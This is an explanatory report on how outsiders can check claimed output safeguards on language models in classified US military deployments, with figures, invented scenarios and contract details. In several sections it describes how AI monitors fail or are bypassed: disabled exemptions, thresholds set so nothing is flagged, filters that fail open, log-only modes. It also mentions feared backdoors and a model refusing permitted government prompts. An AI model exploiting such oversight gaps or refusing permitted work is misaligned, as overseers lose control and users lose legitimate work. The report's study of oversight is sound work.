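# How outsiders can verify hidden AI safeguards in classified and other secure deployments

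## Safeguard pipelines and secure deployments

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Organizations that deploy one seldom let users reach it directly, and the software around it may include a safeguard pipeline, a chain of checks that inspects, changes, blocks or reports the model's inputs and outputs. Companies that supply language models to armed forces and intelligence agencies often say that such checks screen the output for bias, forbidden uses or escalation (a move toward greater threat or use of force in a crisis).

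Many of these models now run in secure deployments, which are systems on classified, air-gapped or otherwise closed networks that the public cannot query or inspect. An outsider is anyone who does not run the pipeline and does not answer to those who do. Outsiders usually cannot see the checks, their settings or their records, so they need another way to confirm that the checks exist and work.

### One request through a pipeline

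Suppose a staff officer at a military headquarters is working on a border crisis. (This example and its numbers are fictional.) A hostile state has moved an armored brigade to its disputed border with an ally, and her commander wants options by evening. She asks an AI chatbot on a classified network for four ways to respond over the next 48 hours, with the risks of each.

The user's request goes first to the wrapper, the software between user and model that holds the prompts, tools and checks. An input check compares the request with the operator's list of forbidden uses. The operator is whoever runs the pipeline and makes claims about it. The check may be a keyword rule or a small classifier. It allows a question about an enemy brigade but might block a request to compile a file on an American journalist.

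The wrapper then adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the officer never sees, and it may also look up information for her. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for secret material. The system searches an isolated library of documents that the user has clearance to read and passes the relevant passages to a commercial model on secure servers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The secrets stay out of the model's training. The model may therefore receive several pages of text when the officer wrote only one sentence.

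The model drafts an answer with four options: a diplomatic protest, extra reconnaissance flights, moving an allied battalion forward, and a missile strike on the brigade's fuel depot. The wrapper then sends the draft back for self-critique, a step in which a model reviews and may revise its own answer. The instruction is something like "find any option that raises the risk of war without saying so, and correct it". The model adds a warning to the strike option. Self-critique doesn't guarantee an improvement, and the model could also have left the draft unchanged or made it worse.

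The revised answer goes to a guard model, a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as acceptable or not. It returns an escalation score of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator has set the threshold at 0.7, so the answer goes through. If the operator had chosen 0.6, the wrapper would have blocked the answer or queued it for human review. Guard models flag some acceptable answers and miss some unacceptable ones. The threshold affects how often each error occurs, and the officer cannot see where the operator has set it.

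Last, the wrapper may log the time, the user, the model version, the score and what happened to the answer, or it may keep very little. German notes that secure systems often erase questions and answers once a session ends. An operator who wants evidence later therefore has to store it somewhere else.

The officer sees only four options and a warning. She would have seen the same thing if someone had switched off the guard model that morning, because a check that lets an answer through leaves no mark on the screen. Some real pipelines have no self-critique step, and others may send only a sample of answers to the guard model. A check's coverage is the share of the model's real traffic that passes through it. Even an excellent guard model with 5% coverage leaves 95% of the answers unexamined.

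### Who runs which part

Several organizations are usually involved in producing an answer like the officer's. The model company trains the model. An integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into a customer's system, supplies much or all of the wrapper. A cloud host owns and runs the servers. The agency is the customer and decides who may use the system and for what. The user types the request and decides whether to act on the reply.

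The best-known American case had this structure. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was one of the few language models approved for the Defense Department's classified networks. German traces that position to a 2024 deal with Palantir, which operated the software platform, and Amazon Web Services, which operated the cloud that hosted the model. Smaller companies supply other layers. Unstructured converts files into a searchable form, Arize AI tests and monitors retrieval systems and the applications built on them, and Ask Sage sells an interface through which government users query commercial models.

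Each of these layers may or may not include a check. The model company, the integrator or the agency may operate a given safeguard pipeline, or two of them may each run a part. A model company can therefore describe its own checks accurately and still know little about what the integrator's software does with an answer afterward.

The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) writes the military's data security requirements for cloud services. Under its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), if company A runs its software on company B's platform in company C's data center, the requirements apply to all three, and the firm with the government contract is ultimately responsible for compliance. Before an agency can use a commercial service, DISA must assess the service and grant it a provisional authorization. An official at the agency must then accept the remaining risk to that agency's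 own information.

Both steps are meant to protect information from theft, tampering and loss. A system can pass them without any escalation check, so a security authorization is poor evidence that a safeguard pipeline exists. Vendors' announcements still tend to group the two under the word "secure".

### Classification, clearance and closed networks

US rules classify information by how much a leak could harm national security. Information is Confidential if a leak could cause damage, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. According to The IT Law Wiki, a person can access classified information only if they have shown the agency head that they are eligible, have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and need to know the information.

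A security clearance only makes someone eligible to see classified information. Need-to-know is a separate judgment, which whoever holds the information makes each time someone asks for it. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs Unstructured, gave German the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and so has no need to read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology, however high her clearance. Likewise, a cleared auditor, meaning an outsider with a security clearance and legal authority to inspect a secure deployment, can see the border-crisis officer's prompts and the documents behind them only if someone agrees that the inspection requires them. The IT Law Wiki says agencies can waive need-to-know for historical researchers and some former officials, but its list of exceptions doesn't include software testers.

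Physical separation comes on top of these rules. An air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet. The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level, based on how sensitive the information is and how much harm its loss or corruption would do. DISA defines Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified material, and Level 6 covers information up to Secret. Users reach Level 6 through SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret communications, or other approved circuits.

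According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, the rules require a Level 6 cloud to be a closed, self-contained environment that connects only to SIPRNet and runs on hardware physically separate from that of public customers. Cleared US citizens operate Microsoft's version. An uncleared engineer at an AI company can't log in from the office to see how the company's model is behaving there.

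Impact Level 7 is less clearly defined. It is not one of DISA's levels, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it a "semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". DISA's guide outlines what Level 6 requires of a host but lists no requirements for Level 7, and it refers readers who need cloud services above Secret to the intelligence community.

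### How widely the US military uses language models

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened a general-purpose chat platform called GenAI.mil in December 2025. By late September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the platform and about half a million were using it nearly every day, according to an official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). One day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a figure from another senior official that is hard to reconcile with the 1.7 million total. Outsiders have no way to tell which is right, even for a simple count of users.

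GenAI.mil offers Google's Gemini and, since August, versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the portal operates at Impact Level 5, so it handles sensitive but unclassified work. It still counts as a secure deployment because the public can't use it. The department plans to put the same kind of models on its Secret and Top Secret networks and into special access programs, which restrict access further.

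The Maven Smart System is closer to the fighting. Palantir built it to combine intelligence and other data for commanders and to speed up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened its access from October 1. Much of the growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

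Maven is more than a language model, so that total doesn't show how much of the work a language model did. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports more specifically that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, whereas the fictional officer requests only four options.

On May 1, 2026, the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on Impact Level 6 and 7 networks "for lawful operational use". The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense reported that some were still settling contract details that day and that the department did not say when the models would be available. Anthropic was not included, after a dispute with the department over limits on use. An official cited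 in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) said the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models by September, including all of Maven's.

### Why ordinary outside testing fails here

Testing a public language model from outside is fairly easy. A researcher opens an account, uses a program to send the model several thousand prompts, scores the answers, and publishes the prompts so that others can repeat the work. Outside researchers can't open an account on a secure deployment. Even insiders may be unable to test in bulk. One official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil had no API, the interface that lets programs send requests to a model. If so, an insider who wanted to try the border crisis 500 times would have had to type it in by hand each time.

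A researcher could instead run the crisis on the commercial version of the same model, but would lack most of the deployed model's input. The researcher can invent an armored brigade, but does not have the system prompt or the classified reports that the wrapper would retrieve. A report that the brigade has only two days of fuel, for example, could make the strike on the depot look either pointless or urgent.

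The model and its settings may also differ. OpenAI described its GenAI.mil product as "a custom ChatGPT" in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and the Pentagon called the finished version "tailored to warfighter needs" when announcing it. Vincent reports that suppliers and deployment methods also vary between classified and unclassified systems. DISA expects a Level 6 cloud to be an exact or close copy of the host's commercial one, but that expectation covers only the infrastructure, not the instructions, guard models and thresholds that someone later installs on it.

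A bad result on the public model is a reason to ask questions about the closed one, and probably a good reason if the two share most of their training. But it can't show how often the closed system fails. A good result is even weaker evidence about the closed system, because the safeguard that produced it may be missing there.

Test results also become outdated as systems change. If outsiders had managed to study Claude inside Maven in March, they would have described a system that no longer existed by September, although the product kept its name. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the older practice of testing once and then deploying indefinitely does not work for models that do many tasks and keep changing, and that the department has not expanded its evaluation capacity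 to match its longer list of suppliers. They are critics of the policy, but the timetable alone makes their point plausible. An outsider who wants to rely on the military's own tests should not assume that those tests were thorough.

Official disclosure has so far done little to fill the gap. When the May agreements came out, it was unclear how the department would use the new tools, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Two months later, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". In November, the Pentagon office that runs Maven, newly renamed the Super Intelligence Office, listed only its two most senior officials on its website. Spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven program, Vincent reported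 in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). A researcher with a question about Maven's checks therefore could not learn from the Pentagon whom to ask.

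## What the claim "our system checks its outputs" asserts

An operator who says "our system checks its outputs" is making at least five claims: that the check exists, that it is the version and configuration the operator described, that it runs on all relevant traffic, that it detects what the operator says it detects, and that a detection changes what happens. An outsider needs different evidence for each claim because some can be true while others are false. For example, a check may exist but not run, or it may run on every answer but detect nothing.

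| Claim | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | An auditor finds the check's code and follows a live request through it | The path from user to model and back contains no such step |
| Version and configuration | The running model, instructions and threshold match the operator's description | Any of them differs from the description |
| Coverage | The number of check results matches a separate count of the answers users received | Users received answers that have no check result |
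| Detection | The check flags known bad outputs at the stated rate, on examples the operator did not choose | It misses far more of them than the stated rate allows |
| Consequence | The wrapper blocks or changes flagged answers, or holds them for a person | Flagged answers reach users unchanged |

Security assessors already divide claims about controls in a similar way. Under the US standards agency NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), a method for securing information systems, they ask whether a control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome.

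The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditing public companies in the United States, also ranks kinds of evidence. Its standard *AS 2201* lists four ways to test a control, from weakest to strongest: asking staff about it, watching it operate, inspecting documents, and performing the control again independently. Under the standard, asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. A press release is even weaker evidence, because its readers can't ask follow-up questions. For a guard model, the strongest test would be to run chosen outputs through it and compare the results with the operator's.

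The standard also notes that showing a control is failing generally takes less evidence than showing it works. This helps outsiders with little access, because they can disprove "we check every answer" by finding one unchecked answer, even though a thousand checked answers wouldn't prove it.

### From "a check is installed" to "harmful outputs are rare"

Most people who hear that a system checks its outputs will conclude that harmful outputs are rare. That conclusion depends on six premises, and each is open to objection.

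*The check exists.* A company can own AI software and employ AI specialists without having the function it advertises. In a criminal case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the founder of a shopping app called nate told investors that AI completed purchases automatically, when the true automation rate was effectively zero, and that he told employees to keep the rate secret. Nate had acquired AI technology and hired data scientists, so invoices and job titles would have seemed to confirm the claim to an investor who looked only at those. The allegations show why evidence that a check exists has to come from the running system.

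*It is the check the operator described.* Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells configurable filters, called guardrails, for language models on its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the company periodically updates the models behind these filters, and the updates apply automatically. An update may well improve the check, but it can also make earlier test results outdated, and AWS recommends that customers keep testing.

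*It runs on every answer that matters.* Microsoft's filter for OpenAI models is on by default, but if it is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says the response data then contains an error message. Unless the wrapper checks for that message, the user sees an ordinary answer. This behavior, which engineers call "failing open", keeps the service available, but the gaps may not be random. A filter could be most likely to time out under heavy load, which might be during a crisis.

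*It detects what the operator says it detects.* The company Workado advertised a tool as 98% accurate at distinguishing AI-written text from human writing. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The FTC's final order bars Workado from advertising the tool's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence. A guard model's measured detection rate likewise applies only to the kind of text in the test, so a rate measured on public test sets may not hold for classified war plans, which those sets don't contain.

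*A detection changes what happens.* False alarms can undermine this premise even when reviewers are conscientious. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are bad, and a guard model flags 80% of those but also 5% of the acceptable ones. Of its 575 flags, 495 are false alarms. Reviewers who find nothing wrong with about six out of seven flags may stop reading carefully.

Something similar has happened with automatic drug warnings in hospitals. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts, or 92.2%. The two most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended, so some of those alerts may still have changed the treatment. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance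 assertions* (2026) describes a worse effect, in which repeated false alarms lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the true ones.

*What gets through is rare.* This depends on how many harmful outputs the model produces in the first place. If each of GenAI.mil's roughly half a million near-daily users received ten answers a day and one answer in 10,000 was harmful, the system would produce 500 harmful answers daily before any check. An operator could publish every statistic about its checks without disclosing the actual number. Harmful outputs may also be rare because the model seldom writes them, even if the check does nothing, so a clean record is weak evidence that a check works.

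### How the losses multiply

Three of the five claims combine into a simple formula:

share of bad outputs stopped = coverage × detection rate × share of detections acted on

Suppose an operator reports 95% coverage, an 80% detection rate, and action on 90% of detections. Each figure sounds high, but together they mean the system stops only about 68% of bad outputs (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90). Out of 1,000 bad outputs, 50 never reach the check. The guard model misses 190 of the remaining 950, and nobody acts on 76 of the 760 it flags. In total, 316 reach users. For the system with 500 harmful answers a day, about 158 would reach users daily.

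If only the weakest figure, the detection rate, were raised to 95%, the system would still stop only 81% of bad outputs. If all three figures were equal, each would have to be above 98% for the system to stop 95%.

The formula depends on whether the check exists and which version is running, though it has no term for either. If the check doesn't exist, coverage is zero, and if a different version is running, the detection rate in the formula is for a different check.

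The formula also assumes that bad outputs are as common in the unchecked traffic as in the rest. If the unchecked 5% of outputs contains half of the bad ones, the system checks only 50% of bad outputs, and the share it stops falls to 36%. The last figure should count only correct detections, because acting on a false alarm stops nothing harmful.

An operator might reply that its pipeline has several checks. If a second check also stopped 68% of bad outputs, and its misses were independent of the first's, the pair would stop about 90%. But two guard models with similar training may miss the same outputs, and then the second adds little. An operator that relies on this argument should report a test of the whole pipeline.

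### Four hard cases

The cases below are invented, and all of them take place on the network of the staff officer with the border crisis.

**A check that only logs.** Suppose the operator had set the threshold at 0.6, so that the officer's answer, which has an escalation score of 0.64, counts as a detection. The guard model records the flag, but the wrapper still shows her the answer. The operator can truthfully say that the system checks its outputs and detects escalation. But the share of detections acted on is zero, so the share of bad outputs stopped is also zero.

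Commercial products offer this setting for good reasons. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" that lets customers try out a guardrail before it blocks anything. Its sample record shows that the guardrail detected violence and took no action. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a newer interface that never blocks content. It returns a score between 0 and 1, and the customer's application determines what happens next. Some Microsoft filters have an "annotate mode", which flags content without filtering it, according to *Guardrail annotations (classic)*.

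A log still has some value because someone who reads it the next morning could correct the system or warn the officer, but it can't help with a decision she makes that evening. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) lists "log-only" among the decisions a control can make, but reserves the term "runtime guardrail" for controls that intervene while the system is running. Outsiders should ask whether an operator's checks only log outputs or also intervene.

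Commanders on the network can turn off the guard model for urgent missions, and they do so for 5% of answers. The operator reports 95% coverage. The officer needs her options by evening, so her request is among the unchecked 5%, as are many of the requests most likely to produce a dangerous answer.

There may be a decent argument for such an exemption, because a wrongly blocked answer could also lead to deaths. The coverage claim is false if the operator's description mentions no exemption, but if the description excludes urgent missions, the claim is true and much narrower than it sounds. The evidence to ask for is a record of who turned the check off, when, and for how many answers.

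Real government services allow some of this flexibility. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* listed "no filters" as a setting for approved customers, and customers on Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for US agencies, had a separate application form. In mid-2025, Microsoft said that filtering was still on by default in Azure Government, but that some abuse-monitoring features were not enabled and customers were responsible for detecting misuse. This doesn't show that any agency has turned its filters off.

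A check can run on every answer and still pass all of them. For example, a guard model might score each answer from 0 to 1 and flag any that score above a threshold. If someone has set the threshold at 1, the check never flags anything. The logs would still be complete, there would be no false alarms, and a cryptographic proof that the check ran would be valid. If 1% of answers were bad, the check would classify 99% of answers correctly while missing every bad one.

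The quickest way to expose an ineffective checker is to feed it outputs it should flag. If it caught 80% of such outputs, it would miss five unrelated examples in a row only about three times in 10,000. Five straight misses would therefore cast serious doubt on the 80% figure, though five examples are far too few to confirm it.

**The check uses a different meaning of "escalation".** The operator trained its guard model to flag answers that recommend the use of force. The model flags the missile strike, but it would pass an answer that only recommended moving an allied battalion toward the border. Many outsiders would call that move escalation too, because it increases the threat to the other side.

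Suppose 100 answers are escalatory in the wider sense and 40 of them recommend force. The guard model flags 38 of those 40 and none of the other 60. Counting only those 40, the operator can honestly report a 95% detection rate, while an outsider using the wider definition would measure 38%.

Koch calls the underlying property policy fidelity, which is whether a control keeps the meaning of the original goal or narrows it into a misleading rule. He argues that requirements such as proportionality call for judgment in context, and that turning them into fixed rules greatly simplifies them. Escalation seems to call for the same kind of judgment. An off-the-shelf filter would probably do worse than the operator's, because Microsoft's standard categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and an order to move a battalion may contain no violent language. To settle what the claim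 means, outsiders need the operator's written definition and a set of labeled examples, including borderline ones.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Claims-based assurance is a way to set out this kind of reasoning so that others can examine it. The developer states a claim, presents evidence, and argues that the evidence supports the claim. Broad claims break down into narrower ones that someone can test.

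*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for the US military. Its authors work at the Defense Department's AI office, the MITRE Corporation and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The paper defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, as long as it operates within its defined scope. An assurance claim is a statement that the relevant stakeholders need sufficient confidence in. An assurance case is the structured argument, supported by evidence, that the claim is true.

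The process has three phases. In the preparation phase, developers describe the system, define the claims and decide what evidence would support them. They then test the system, fix problems and test again until stakeholders accept the assurance case. After the system enters service, they monitor it, verify its configuration, and reassess it regularly and after major changes. These steps address the version problem directly.

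For the officer's network, one claim might be that at least 95% of planning answers pass through the guard model. The evidence could be a count of guard-model results and a count of answers delivered to users. The argument would be that separate systems produced the counts, so a fault in one would show up as a mismatch. An uncleared outsider who saw only this outline could still ask whether the count of delivered answers includes urgent missions.

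*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a longer example for a hypothetical public AI assistant. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise a certain risk above a set threshold. This rests on narrower claims, including that the tested safeguards are a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones, and that the safeguards will remain in place and effective throughout the deployment. The example concerns novices who try to misuse the assistant. A military version would also have to cover authorized users who ask legitimate questions and get dangerous answers.

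The method does not guarantee a high standard. Kapusta and colleagues set no required level of performance or risk and leave the choice of reviewers to each system's assurance plan. A program could follow every step and still accept a pipeline that stops 68% of bad outputs, with only insiders reviewing the case.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. An operator's claim about a secure deployment is fragile as long as outsiders cannot repeat the test. But Seth and Sankarapu think behavioral tests are often adequate for properties such as bias and robustness, though not for the absence of hidden objectives. Most claims about output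 checks seem testable in this way, so the main obstacle for outsiders is access.

Vague wording is another obstacle, and operators could remove it without revealing secrets. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. Phrases such as "as appropriate" often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept a commitment. Those policies concern catastrophic risks, but the claim "our system checks its outputs" is at least as vague.

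Koch's remedy is to specify every control by seven items: who acts, what the action is, what it affects, under what conditions, what the control decides, what evidence it leaves and who is accountable. For the officer's network, the claim might read: "On any mission, including urgent ones, when the model answers a planning request that could affect forces near a border, the wrapper holds the answer for the duty officer if its escalation score is above 0.7. The wrapper records the score, the threshold and the guard model's version, and the program office is accountable for the result."

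## What the contracts promise and who can see inside

Such a specific claim belongs in a contract, where the customer can hold the operator to it. Outsiders have seen little of the contracts for using language models on American classified networks. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreement, and a lawsuit has revealed much of Anthropic's arrangement. Outsiders know about Google's contract only from news reports.

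| Arrangement | Who controls the checks | Who sees the traffic | Who could report a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agreement of February 2026 | OpenAI, by its own account | OpenAI's classifiers, and possibly its cleared staff | OpenAI's cleared staff or department personnel |
| Claude on Palantir's platform | Anthropic through training, before deployment; Palantir and the department afterward | Palantir's software and the department; Anthropic sees nothing | Palantir or department personnel |
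| Google, agreement of April 2026 | Google, which must reportedly adjust its filters when the government asks | Not reported | Department personnel, and Google staff if any have access |

Everyone in the last column either runs part of the system or answers to someone who does, so none of them is an outsider.

### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI reached its agreement with the department on February 27, 2026, and published its own account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the next day. According to that account, the models run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that OpenAI operates. The stack is a safeguard pipeline that includes classifiers, which serve as guard models, and OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over it. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", which could mean reading flagged prompts every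 day or attending a monthly meeting.

OpenAI's three red lines rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company claims that its deployment will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses them.

"Independently" here means without relying on the department's word, which has some value. But OpenAI runs the checks, and outsiders have only its account of whether they work. OpenAI says the checks exist but gives no coverage figure or detection rate, and it doesn't specify whether a hit blocks the answer, alerts a person or is logged. It also plans to update the classifiers, so any description of them will go out of date.

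Outsiders can confirm that the deal exists, because the department listed OpenAI in its May announcement. They can also compare the clauses OpenAI has quoted with the red lines, and the two don't quite match. The red line on weapons has no exceptions, but the quoted clause forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen it. The clause gives a date for one directive on autonomous weapons but not for law and policy in general, and it is unclear whether a court would accept OpenAI's reading.

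The quoted clauses also don't mention the safety stack. OpenAI lists the stack as part of the agreement, but an outsider can't tell whether the contract requires the company to run it, or in what form.

OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself, which a cloud-only deal excludes. That seems reasonable for a drone that has lost its radio link. But the argument does not cover a cloud model that proposes targets for other systems to strike, and Claude was already generating targets through Maven during the campaign against Iran.

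On March 2, after discussions with the department, OpenAI announced additional wording on surveillance. The new clause forbids the department to "intentionally" use the system for domestic spying on Americans, including with personal data that the government buys commercially. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. The word "intentionally" is a problem for any classifier, because a classifier reads text, which often doesn't reveal what the user intends. An analyst who asks for everything known about a list of phone numbers may not mention, or even know, that some belong to Americans.

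If the department broke the terms, OpenAI could terminate the contract, but it would first have to notice the breach. The company mentions no other remedy.

### Claude on Palantir's platform

OpenAI also claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's, because other companies had relied mainly on usage policies. Anthropic's court filings partly support this.

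The filings come from a dispute over two limits in Anthropic's terms, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The department insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of defense work. Anthropic sued in two courts in March 2026.

Anthropic states in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, that it has no ongoing access to Claude once the model is running on a partner's platform. It says it can't operate or read any classifier or monitoring system there, directly see how the department uses Claude, or enforce its usage policy. According to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), an Anthropic executive said in March that the company could supply updates only if the government and its cloud provider approved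 them, and that it could not read users' prompts.

In August, a federal judge found it undisputed that Anthropic has no back-door access to deployed models (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in claiming this, since it was trying to show that it could not sabotage anything. But its opponent ran the systems in question and had every reason to contradict it, so the lack of dispute is much better evidence than a company announcement.

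The order also describes an actual check on Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't intervene or affect the model's behavior, and Anthropic, which trained the model, can't see the scores. The order mentions scores only for prompts. If the monitor doesn't score answers, it would miss a dangerous answer to an ordinary question. The border-crisis officer's request for four options would probably score low, whatever the model wrote back.

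The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, but the company still could not see the prompts.

In a memo dated March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and that the department would be operating a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. In a filing that month, the government warned that Anthropic's access to military infrastructure "would introduce unacceptable risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. The California court wrote that by August the government had backed away from the backdoor claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

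The government then won in the other court with an argument that didn't depend on a backdoor. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a second designation by two votes to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the majority answered the point about the missing "kill switch" by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using systems "trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department therefore "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

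Both courts could be right about the facts. Anthropic can do nothing to a model after deployment, but the training it did beforehand still determines much of what the model will refuse. The department and the cloud hosts test each new Claude model before use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. The department nevertheless argued that the model might contain biases the department couldn't see. The California judge noted that the government's record did not discuss why testing would fail to find them. If the department's worry is sound, even a customer running the system can't fully confirm what is inside it, and outsiders can confirm less.

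The California ruling set aside only the designation under the first statute, so the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld still keeps Claude out of defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was apparently still undecided on November 20, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it.

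The outcome could affect OpenAI's arrangement too. Bot Mutiny reports that one of the department's reasons for excluding Anthropic was the company's ability to alter "system guardrails and model weights". OpenAI claims the same kind of control over its safety stack and presents it as a protection. The two companies' legal positions differ because the majority tied the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term that OpenAI has accepted. But Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A company in that position might hesitate to let a classifier block a commander's request.

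### What happens when a supplier asks

A supplier that can't see the traffic can still ask about it. The government says that after the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about Claude's role in it, and that Palantir told the Pentagon. Anthropic disputes this and maintains that it has not discussed specific operations with partners beyond routine technical matters (Mathews, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

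Michael's memo nevertheless cited the questioning as a reason Anthropic posed a greater risk, so the next supplier that suspects something will know that asking questions can be held against it.

Users are a better source of complaints, but they mostly complain when a safeguard blocks their work. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the government and its partners to fix it. Users are less likely to report a safeguard that lets a bad answer through, because they may be satisfied with the answer.

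### What Palantir documents

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Mathews, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs." That makes Palantir the natural company to ask about checks on Claude's answers, but its public documentation has more information about secrecy than about those checks.

Palantir states in *AIP security and privacy*, which covers its Artificial Intelligence Platform, that no employee of an outside firm hosting the models has access to prompts or answers. It says these firms discard the data as soon as the answer is complete and don't use it to retrain their models. Palantir bases these statements on technical and contractual guarantees that it obtains before it offers a model. The page describes the platform in general and doesn't mention Maven, but its account fits what Anthropic told the courts.

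For guardrails, the same page lists access controls, encryption, auditing, tools for tracing what an AI system did, and seven ethical principles, one of which is "Acknowledge technology limits". It describes no check that scores or blocks a model's answer. Palantir's software may well support such checks, and a customer could add its own, but an outsider can't learn from this page whether any deployment has one.

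Most customers would welcome a supplier that keeps no records of their use. A hospital doesn't want a model company reading its patients' records, and an army has stronger reasons to keep its plans secret. But such a supplier can't count the answers, work out the coverage, or notice that someone has removed a filter. The only records are those that Palantir or the customer chooses to store.

### Google's adjustable filters

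In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for all lawful purposes. The contract's text is not public. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, a source confirmed the deal, and The Information reported that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

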